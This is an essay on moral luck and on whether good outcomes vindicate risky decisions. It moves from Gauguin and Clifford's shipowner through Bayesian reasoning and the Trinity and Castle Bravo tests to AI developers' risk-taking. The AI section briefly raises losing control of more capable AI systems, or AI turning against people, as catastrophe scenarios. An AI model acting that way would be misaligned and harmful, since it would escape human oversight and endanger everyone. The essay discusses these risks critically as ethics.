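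People who deny that luck affects blame can grant that the successful Gauguin may gain a way of living with what he did. Enoch (2008), in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, rejects Williams's suggestion that these people hope to protect what matters most in life from luck. Enoch accepts that luck can profoundly affect how well someone's life goes and denies only that it affects how blameworthy they are. On his view, the successful Gauguin has had a luckier life than the failed one, but both deserve the same blame for leaving.

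### Whether the choice was already reasonable or unreasonable

The obvious objection to Williams is that Gauguin's decision was reasonable or unreasonable on the day he made it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what he should have considered, including what would happen to his family, what signs of talent he had shown and whether Tahiti was likely to help. If he had never painted anything and merely felt he had greatness in him, his decision would have been irrational even if he went on to paint masterpieces. He could still cite the masterpieces in his defence afterwards, but he would not have had that justification when he made the decision.

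Williams's best reply is that we can't get an answer from this list. Early sketches may show promise, but not whether someone will do great work, and no expert can settle the matter. But a rule for such cases can depend on how likely great work is, given Gauguin's evidence, and whether that chance justifies what his family will lose, rather than on how convinced he is. If nobody can say whether the chance is one in three or one in a thousand, that is a reason not to make other people bear the risk.

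Gauguin's choice might also be defensible before he starts painting. Susan Mendus, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks art is so valuable that he would have reason to consider the attempt worthwhile even if he failed. This may overvalue art, but he and his wife could have argued about that claim before he left.

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor include Gauguin among their examples of supposed luck in consequences. They hold that people are responsible for an action's results only in light of what they could have assessed before acting. Enoch makes a similar point about rationality with his comparison to the basketball coach.

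Williams could answer that we care how well the coach decides because she makes such choices every week. He thinks regret about a method of deciding makes sense only where there is a series of similar cases, and Gauguin's choice isn't part of one. But people can make one-off decisions badly. A patient may choose only once in her life whether to have a dangerous operation, and if she ignores the surgeon's figures, she has chosen foolishly even if she recovers. Williams allows that we might take Gauguin less seriously if he hadn't thought about his situation as carefully as it permitted. Williams's reply explains why Gauguin will later care more about the result than about how he deliberated, but it doesn't show that the result changes how well he deliberated.

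Williams also appeals to agent-regret, arguing that it would be insane to expect rational people to feel no special regret about harm they caused by accident. That seems right, but a driver can be horrified by an accident he caused and still correctly believe that he was justified in driving.

### Whether an absence of regret is enough

Another objection is that Williams confuses being glad of a decision with being justified in making it. A defender could reply that Gauguin's gladness goes deeper than pleasure at a good result, because success has given him the life from which he now judges everything else.

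Lang tests this with a Gauguin who paints badly for years. At first he is disappointed and regrets leaving, but later he comes to believe that the attempt was what mattered, and his regret disappears. His outlook has changed as deeply as the successful painter's, so if a new outlook were enough to justify leaving, he would be justified too. Williams could insist that only a real achievement counts. But then the achievement itself would justify the choice, and Williams had denied that Gauguin's case is simply one in which the value of art outweighs moral values.

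A person's outlook can change for the worse. A man who abandons his children may stop missing them, which shows something about him but not whether he was entitled to leave. Lang says that Williams gives us too little to distinguish a Gauguin to whom moral criticism no longer applies from one who has just stopped heeding it.

### Affirming a wrong decision

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) gives a better account of how people can be glad of something they shouldn't have done. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) defines all-in regret as a preference that something in the past had gone differently, strong enough that you would change it if you could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, so you can't hold both towards the same thing at once. Wallace argues that loving someone, or being devoted to a project, commits you to affirming whatever was necessary for that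 person or project to exist. He calls this the affirmation dynamic.

Wallace's main example is a girl of 14 who decides to have a child she can't properly care for. She comes to love the child, and because this child would never have existed if she had waited, she can't wish that she had. The decision was still wrong, and in his view her inability to regret it doesn't justify it afterwards. He thinks the same is true of Gauguin.

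The girl's case is particularly damaging to Williams's view because it involves so little luck. Lang notes that the girl could have foreseen that she would love her child and be unable to regret having it. If that inability justified her decision, she could have justified it in advance by predicting her feelings.

A simpler example appears in Nagel's review of the book in the London Review of Books. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss your flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. You can't regret that he broke his promise, but he still shouldn't have broken it. (He had no idea that the plane would crash, of course. If he had known, breaking the promise would have been a kindness.)

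Affirmation can also be conditional. Nagel quotes an example from Wallace in which a parent carelessly starts a fire and a firefighter rescues the children. The parent celebrates the rescue without reservation but would much prefer that there had been no fire, so celebrating the rescue doesn't involve affirming the carelessness.

Wallace thinks that Gauguin should look back less contentedly than the young mother, with "deep ambivalence", both affirming his decision and regretting it. Her child has the strongest complaint against her but is glad to be alive and doesn't wish that she had decided differently. Gauguin's family gain nothing from his paintings, and their complaint is as strong as ever.

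Alan Thomas objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that letting Gauguin both affirm and regret his past undermines the rest of Wallace's account. Affirmation was supposed to exclude regret because each is a wholehearted, overall verdict on the past. If Gauguin can have both, it's no longer clear why the young mother can't. Wallace could say that Gauguin alternates between the two attitudes, but Thomas points out that there is then no single attitude Gauguin ought to have.

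Wallace thinks that if you exist only because two of your ancestors met in a refugee camp, being glad of your life may commit you to affirming the war that put them there. Nagel doubts that affirmation reaches that far back, and proposes something like a statute of limitations, which would let people take most of history as given.

These objections weaken Wallace's theory of what people must feel, but they don't affect his distinction between preferring that something happened and thinking that the person who did it was justified. The example of the broken promise illustrates that distinction without relying on any theory of ambivalence.

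### Passengers who are glad they sailed

The same distinction applies to Clifford's shipowner. Suppose his ship is unsound and an inspection would keep it in port for a month. He sends it out at once, and it arrives safely because the weather stays calm. Nora, one of the emigrants, reaches her dying father in time to speak to him. Peter and Ruth meet and fall in love on the voyage, then marry and have a son.

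All three are glad that the ship sailed when it did. But Nora would have preferred that the owner repair the ship during the winter, when it lay idle, and still send it out on the same day. Like the parent in the fire, she can welcome what happened and still wish that nobody had been careless. Peter and Ruth can too, if winter repairs would have left them on the same voyage.

Suppose instead that there was no earlier chance to inspect the ship. A month's delay would have put Peter and Ruth on different ships, and their son would never have been born. If Wallace is right, they can't wish, all things considered, that the owner had done his duty.

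This doesn't make his decision a good one. On the figures used earlier, inspecting first was better by 85, so the expected benefits of leaving early would have had to be worth more than that to make skipping the inspection the better choice. The owner couldn't have foreseen this marriage. For all he knew, a later voyage was just as likely to bring two strangers together, so the possibility of a romance was no reason to skip the inspection.

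The couple's gladness also doesn't settle whether the other passengers can complain. Peter and Ruth can forgive the owner for endangering them, but they can't forgive him on behalf of a widower in the next cabin who gained nothing from leaving early. If people have a right against unreasonable danger, the widower could have refused to sail in an uninspected ship, and on Frick's account that gives him a complaint. Even Peter and Ruth have no particular reason to be grateful to the owner, who was trying to save money.

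If the ship had sunk, no one would have survived to be glad, but the owner would have made the same decision on the same evidence. So the survivors' gladness can't show that he decided well.

### Three things "he was right" can mean

When the ship arrives safely, the owner's friends may say that events have vindicated him. They could mean that his decision was justified, that the result is welcome, or that the people who warned him were mistaken. These claims have different grounds, and only the first is vindication in the strict sense.

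| | What it depends on | The unsound ship that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision was justified** | The dangers, benefits and alternatives, given the owner's evidence | False |
| **The result is welcome** | What happened, compared with what else might have happened | True for everyone who would rather be alive than drowned, and especially for Peter and Ruth |
| **The critics were mistaken** | What they had actually said | True of anyone who said the ship would sink on this voyage, and false of anyone who said it needed an inspection |

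An objectivist would fill in the top row differently, by asking whether any alternative would have turned out better. But this is still a different question from whether Peter and Ruth are glad, because they would have the same reason to be glad even if a month's delay had led to two happier marriages between other passengers.

A justified decision can have a terrible result, as when Parfit's doctor gives a patient an almost certain cure and the patient dies from it. Critics of an unjustified decision can also be mistaken about what is wrong with it. Suppose someone had warned the shipowner that his rudder was broken, when in fact the rudder was fine and the hull was rotten. The critic would have been mistaken, but the owner still shouldn't have sent the ship out.

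People often move from the second claim to the third because warnings are easy to remember as predictions. If they remember "That ship isn't safe" as "he said it would sink", the ship's safe arrival seems to refute the warning. But someone who put the chance of sinking at 10% expected the ship to arrive, so a single safe voyage gives him at most a reason to wonder whether 10% was slightly too high.

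## What a good outcome shows about the size of the risk

The shipowner's friends could admit that reaching port doesn't justify a reckless decision, but argue that it is evidence the decision was never very reckless. Dangerous ships sink more often than safe ones, so a ship that arrives is a little more likely to have been safe.

### How much a safe voyage shows

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. For each hypothesis, you multiply its probability before the outcome by the probability of the outcome if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

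Suppose an insurer thinks a ship is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% chance of sinking on each voyage. The ship has a 99% chance of arriving if its risk is 1%, and an 80% chance if its risk is 20%. If it arrives, the probability that its risk is 20% falls from 50% to (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99), or about 45%.

| | Probability that the ship is the dangerous kind | Chance of sinking on the next voyage |
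|---|---|---|
| **Before any voyage** | 50% | 10.5% |
| **After one safe voyage** | 45% | 9.5% |
| **After ten safe voyages** | 11% | 3.0% |
| **After twenty safe voyages** | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One safe voyage shows so little because both kinds of ship usually arrive. If the ship had sunk on its first voyage, the probability that it was the dangerous kind would have risen to 95%. A safe voyage shows even less when the risks are smaller. If the insurer thought the chance of sinking was equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million, a safe voyage would lower the probability of the greater risk from 50% to 49.975%. It would take about 2,200 safe voyages to bring it down to 10%.

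These figures also hold only if the voyages are independent and equally dangerous. Ten safe crossings in one calm summer are little evidence that a ship would survive a winter storm. The earlier voyages of Clifford's ship were evidence that it had once been seaworthy, but weaker evidence that it still was, because it had aged with each one.

A single success can show far more when the danger comes entirely from ignorance of one fixed fact. Suppose a cook serves his guests a wild mushroom that, on his evidence, has a 20% chance of belonging to a deadly species. If they are all well a week later, the species is harmless and anyone may eat it.

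Evidence gained by taking a risk can justify a later decision without justifying the original one. The safe meal doesn't change what the cook had reason to believe when he served it, but it does give him a good reason to serve the same species next week. Similarly, someone who buys the ship after ten safe voyages may be justified in sending it out on evidence that its first owner didn't have.

A good outcome can also count in the owner's favour if his critics don't know what he knew. He may have had a private survey that put the risk at 1%, or only evidence that put it at 20%. If the critics consider these equally likely, and the survey would have been accurate, the safe arrival raises the probability that he had the survey from 50% to about 55%. This is weak evidence that his decision was justified, and it becomes worthless once the critics can ask to see the survey.

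### Near misses

Hindsight bias makes disasters look more predictable than they were, while good outcomes can make a disaster seem less likely than it was. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA staff to judge a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

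In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. They seem to have felt safer without necessarily believing that failure was less likely, so Bayes' rule can't easily explain their choice.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they describe it to themselves. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used stories about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

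The details of a good outcome can show that the risk was larger than the outcome alone suggests. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the emigrants' ship is dangerous, and then it arrives half full of water. If this happens on 15% of voyages by dangerous ships but only 1% of voyages by safe ones, the probability that the ship is dangerous rises to about 94%. Anyone who records only that the ship arrived will lower their estimate of the danger when they should raise it sharply.

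### When nobody would be left to see the bad outcome

Anyone who looks back will find that no catastrophe has killed everyone, however great the danger was, because such a catastrophe would have left nobody to look back. Shipwrecks are different because people ashore can count them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record can understate the risk of catastrophes that people are unlikely to survive. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. That gives a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive and a 45% chance of extinction. Among the histories that leave survivors, only 5 in 55, or about 9%, include an eruption. The real chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

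The gap grows as survival becomes less likely. For events certain to cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They apply this to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without disaster. They do not find this record reassuring, since nobody would be here to discuss it if one of those collisions had destroyed the planet.

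Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian, Jill, who would have survived to see a fatal eruption on Earth. She sees that there hasn't been one and concludes that such eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, knows everything she knows about Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack, but Thomas can't see how he could learn anything more about volcanoes from that.

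The revolver case illustrates the same point. Suppose the sleeping stranger wakes and learns that someone aimed the revolver at him and pulled the trigger fifty times, spinning the cylinder before each pull. He should suspect that the gun was empty, even though he could never have woken to learn that he had been shot, because with one round in the gun he would have had only about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving.

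Thomas's explanation of the 5.5 is that Ćirković and colleagues use only part of the evidence. Suppose there have been eleven periods and one eruption, which people survived. Compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two with the hypothesis that it is one in eleven:

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
- Given that people survived, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two, because survivors of a violent world have usually been lucky enough to have few eruptions.

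The combined evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to one. So although survivors of a violent world would tend to see fewer eruptions than usual, people who see few eruptions should still conclude that they probably don't live in such a world.

Thomas makes a similar criticism of a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. The three researchers worried that a species might need a long time to evolve observers, who would then find a long safe past whatever the risk. Thomas answers that the safe past is still evidence of a low risk, even if observers couldn't have existed without it.

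The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If a thousand planets each faced a 1% risk of extinction ten times, and another thousand each faced a 20% risk ten times, about 904 of the safer planets and 107 of the more dangerous ones would survive. A randomly chosen surviving planet would have an 11% chance of being a dangerous one, just like the ship after ten voyages. An opponent might object that there is only one Earth and that we already know we exist. If we take our existence for granted before asking about the risk, our survival can't change the estimate.

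Thomas admits that his answer depends on disputed questions about how people should reason when they don't know who or where they are. His view is nevertheless more convincing, especially about risks that people take knowingly. Someone alive before a gamble can assign a probability to dying in it and, if she survives, can still compare that probability with what happened.

Whether Thomas or his opponents are right makes little difference for a single gamble. Surviving it lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 45% if he is right and leaves it at 50% if they are.

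### The Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had told colleagues that such a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told Robert Oppenheimer that the work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of igniting the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

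Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a report in August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose. The nuclei would pass energy to electrons, which would radiate it away. Because air is transparent, most of this radiation would escape without heating anything. Where the three men were unsure of the physics, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that any sufficiently energetic nuclei that touched would react.

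Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any then planned could produce them. At that scale the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light. The report still mentioned a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked adequate experimental support.

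Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes that ending and says that the project went ahead with Trinity despite the remaining doubt. But the report is dated thirteen months after the test, so its ending can't have been a warning that anyone ignored. Other evidence better supports his main point, that those in charge did not *know* ignition was impossible. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". James Conant, a senior scientific adviser who watched the explosion, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

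The physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood removed the doubt in 1979, when they concluded that no explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear detonation in the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

So the danger of ignition did not make the test wrong in the fact-relative sense. Lara's drive might have killed someone if a pedestrian had stepped into the road, but no bad luck in New Mexico could have set the atmosphere on fire. The danger also didn't make the test wrong relative to the beliefs of someone who, like Bethe, was sure ignition was impossible. For anyone who believed there was a real chance of ignition, whether the test was wrong relative to their beliefs depends on how large they thought that chance was and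 whether the test was worth the risk.

The evidence-relative verdict is harder to reach, because the physicists' evidence included the possibility that they had made a mistake. Suppose that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that if this one did, there was a one in a thousand chance of ignition. The overall chance would have been one in a million. More than two billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected death toll would have been over 2,000, without counting future generations.

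The benefits had also changed by July. Compton had compared the danger with a Nazi victory, but Germany had already surrendered. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, examines how political, security and safety concerns conflicted in setting its date. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and it mattered to him whether the bomb worked. People were also still dying in the war with Japan, so delaying the test risked more deaths. If the chance of ignition was one in a million, the planners needed to show that a few more weeks of checking would have done more harm than good, but they could reasonably ignore a chance many times smaller. The smaller chance seems more likely, provided that the wartime calculations exaggerated the danger as carefully as the 1946 report did.

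Trinity was like the cook's mushroom because the danger came from not knowing a fixed fact. Thomas's view implies that the survivors had excellent evidence that a bomb of that size would not ignite the air. Ćirković and colleagues would trust this inference less, but they accept evidence that doesn't depend on anyone having survived, which the later physics provides. Neither view would justify assuming that the next test was safe. In 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the sea might ignite, which Trinity had not tested.

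### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but it produced fifteen. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives their estimated range as four to eight megatons, so the yield was almost twice their maximum. They had underestimated the fuel's energy. They were relying on lithium-6, which made up only 40% of the fuel's lithium, but the rest also contributed to the explosion.

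Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. The authorities had to evacuate them. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes a May 1954 petition from Marshall Islanders to end the tests, and decisions to delay the islanders' return to Rongelap Atoll because it was still unsafe.

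The test was wrong in the fact-relative sense if its benefits could not justify what it did to the islanders. It was not wrong in the belief-relative sense if the planners were sure that the yield would stay below eight megatons and that such an explosion would endanger nobody. Whether it was wrong in the evidence-relative sense depends on whether the planners had reason to allow for a much larger explosion. The harm doesn't settle that question, just as the survival of the atmosphere didn't settle it for Trinity. The planners were testing a new kind of fuel, which gave them reason to distrust their estimate and to evacuate the nearest islands beforehand.

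Bravo also gave people reason to trust such estimates less in future. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that experts' ranges for untested weapons were wrong 1% of the time or 20% of the time. One result within the predicted range would lower the probability of the 20% rate to 45%, while one outside it, like Bravo's, would raise it to 95%.

The calculations about the atmosphere were more cautious than Bravo's predicted range because Konopinski and his colleagues tried to exaggerate the danger rather than make a best guess. But they could exaggerate only the reactions they had thought of. If they had overlooked an important one, as Bravo's designers did, they might have underestimated the danger despite their generous assumptions about nitrogen.

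## AI developers and a future without catastrophe

Most of the physicists at Trinity thought there was almost no danger of igniting the atmosphere. By contrast, the people who run today's leading AI companies say publicly that their work could be very dangerous. They worry about losing control of AI systems more capable than people, and about criminals or governments using such systems as weapons.

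If AI developers build the systems they are aiming for and no catastrophe follows, that outcome alone would not show whether the risk was justified. Given the evidence available today, the risk might be unjustified, in which case the developers were lucky or the danger was never as large as it seemed. Or it might be justified because every alternative has worse prospects.

### What company leaders say they believe

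In 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25% (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). His estimate covers disasters that most people would survive, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". According to Häggström, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023.

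Amodei still considers the risk serious but no longer likes to give a single figure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, argued that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and safety work needed time to catch up. When CNN asked him about the odds of AI killing people, he said there was some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high". According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he added that quoting a figure such as 10% makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments do.

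Amodei (2026) repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small.

He is right that a developer shouldn't treat its own future choices as a matter of chance. But it doesn't control what competitors and governments will do, and dividing the future into paths doesn't remove the need for an overall estimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the world takes a path with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 40% chance that it takes one with a 30% risk. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 13%. A developer needs one such estimate for each of its options.

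OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious. The company said it would be delighted if they turned out to be right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential". That is a promise to act on the possibility of danger, so the company can't excuse failing to take precautions by later pointing out that the sceptics were right.

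On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

### What they have done about it

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model from November 2026 to January 2027, to better protect the model against theft and improve its behaviour. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. Under a rule it is trying out, it won't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable until 14 days after the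 new model's training ends. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Critics doubt that these measures amount to much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training was due to start or when it does. Anthropic also released a new model ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more in November. (The post concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where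 a false statement would be legally risky.)

Whether the companies were careful enough depends less on the length of the delay than on whether they had good evidence, when training resumed, that they had dealt with the danger. Six weeks might be enough time to fix a particular security problem but far too little to learn how to control a new kind of system.

### Why a stated belief in danger matters

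Clifford's shipowner could say that he sincerely thought his ship was safe. A developer who thought that AI risks were fictitious could say the same, and building AI would not be wrong relative to that developer's beliefs, however poorly the evidence supported them. Amodei and Altman can't defend themselves this way. If their statements are sincere, they exposed other people to what they believed was a serious risk.

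Their statements might not be sincere. *Same Song, New Ticker* suggests that warnings about dangerous AI are partly a sales technique. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, claimed instead that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose their words to sound sensible in public. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Public statements are therefore evidence of what developers believe, but not proof, and people within a company may have very different beliefs.

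Believing that an act is seriously dangerous doesn't make it wrong relative to the agent's beliefs. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 10% chance of killing a patient may still be right, relative to those beliefs, to operate if the patient will certainly die without it. Amodei thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. His company's work is wrong relative to his beliefs only if he thinks it had a better option, such as a longer delay. He writes in his essays that the industry has been moving too fast, which makes it harder to avoid asking whether he thinks so. He could reply that he wants everyone to slow down together and that slowing much further alone would do more harm than good.

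Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A promise like this is weak because the company's leaders could talk themselves out of their doubts, as the shipowner did when an inspection would have cost him money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before the essay appeared, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The sale is a good reason for Amodei to let people with no stake in the company examine the evidence, and for everyone else to judge the company by that evidence as well as by its beliefs. It doesn't show that his beliefs are wrong or insincere.

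### Häggström's argument

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, that AI companies' race to build more powerful systems is morally impermissible. He begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing the driver and all three passengers, and any sane passenger would say no if the driver asked whether to try it.

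Häggström acknowledges three differences between the taxi and the release of a powerful AI model:

- Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe.
- Both the possible benefit and the possible loss are far greater, since AI might do enormous good or kill eight billion people.
- The taxi driver asked his passengers for permission, while Altman has asked almost nobody.

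He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The second is the least convincing, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, so the comparison depends on how much each grows.

Häggström accepts some risks, such as a traffic manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of a fatal crash. If a model had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He judges the present danger to be well into double-digit percentages, so he doesn't need to resolve that dispute. He also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that the risk is small before they release anything.

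A sceptic could reject Häggström's estimate of the chance of disaster and accept the rest of his argument. If the chance is tiny, and the developers can show this, their conduct may be permissible by his own standard. His argument is about the evidence available when the developers act, so a safe result would not refute it.

His point about consent doesn't depend on the outcome either, because even if a happy public forgave the developers in 2045, the developers would still have lacked permission in 2025. He admits that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't transfer well to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, but otherwise some people would face a risk they hadn't agreed to. He therefore wants democratic approval from voters who understand the danger, and he thinks present elections don't come close to providing it.

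### Two per cent at a time

Häggström takes the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It means the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. In 2023 Aaronson put his own at 2%. He argued that many other things might wipe people out, and that the hope of AI preventing them was worth a risk of that size.

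Suppose that other dangers give humanity a 5% chance of extinction this century, and that AI would reduce this to 1% but would itself have a 2% chance of killing everyone. The total risk with AI is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%, so building it is safer than never building it. But if ten more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI to 1%, and waiting would add half a percentage point of risk from other causes, the total would fall to about 2.5%. On these figures, Aaronson's reason supports building AI, but after the ten years of research rather than now.

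Häggström warns against applying the parameter separately to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. At 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 independent releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each could be no more than about one in 1,700.

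Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 2% comes entirely from uncertainty about one fact that applies to every model, such as whether a common training method makes AI systems turn against people. If the first release goes well, the other 34 are safe too, so the chance of surviving all of them is 98%. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Models share many methods, so experience with one is some evidence about the next. But a more capable model may be dangerous in ways that a weaker one could not have revealed, just as the Trinity test did not settle whether an underwater bomb would ignite the sea.

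Someone who considers only the latest release may therefore accept every release, even though they would find the combined risk unacceptable. The same problem arises if Lara judges each of fifty drunk drives home separately. Getting through thirty-five releases without a catastrophe would not show that the total risk had been low, because even with a 2% risk per release, the chance of doing so is about half.

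Another question is whose parameter should count. Aaronson described his as a matter of individual judgment. A person who accepts a 2% chance of dying for the benefits of AI may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow that they may accept it on behalf of people who would refuse.

### The defence that rivals would be worse

Developers often say that if they held back, less careful people would build the same thing. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even if he stayed out, according to Scher and colleagues.

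A careful AI company could have a good defence, based on the evidence, for joining the race. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the company stays out. If it joins, other companies copy its safety practices, which lowers the chance by three percentage points, but the added competition makes everyone hurry, which raises it. If hurrying adds two points, the chance is 9%, so joining was the better choice, though the risk is still terrible. If hurrying adds four, the chance is 11%, and joining made things worse.

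Amodei thinks Anthropic's effect is favourable. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts good safety practices and uses competition for staff and customers to make other companies match them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also admits that leading the field speeds it up. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

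This objection has some historical support. Häggström describes how OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group believed it would be more responsible than the last, and the result was four companies in the race. Their reasoning may explain their actions, but Häggström points out that it doesn't automatically excuse them.

All four companies could be right that stopping alone would make things worse, while all would do better by slowing down together. In that case, continuing to develop AI might be justified, but refusing to negotiate would not be. Amodei and OpenAI now ask for common standards. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

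Even if the threat from rivals justifies building a model, it may not justify skipping a test to release it a month earlier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This supports the claim that one country can't stop AI on its own, but it also suggests that American companies acting together could spend a few months on safety without losing their lead over China.

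Frick's test for wronging gives a similar result. If a company really lowers the danger that everyone faces, people would be irrational to refuse to let it proceed, so it probably doesn't wrong them. They could reasonably refuse if it raises the danger.

The absence of a catastrophe would do little to confirm this defence. People could tell whether a company had improved matters only if they knew what its rivals would have done without it.

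### The defence that delay costs lives

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, many people will die because of each year of delay, and their deaths matter as much as deaths in a catastrophe.

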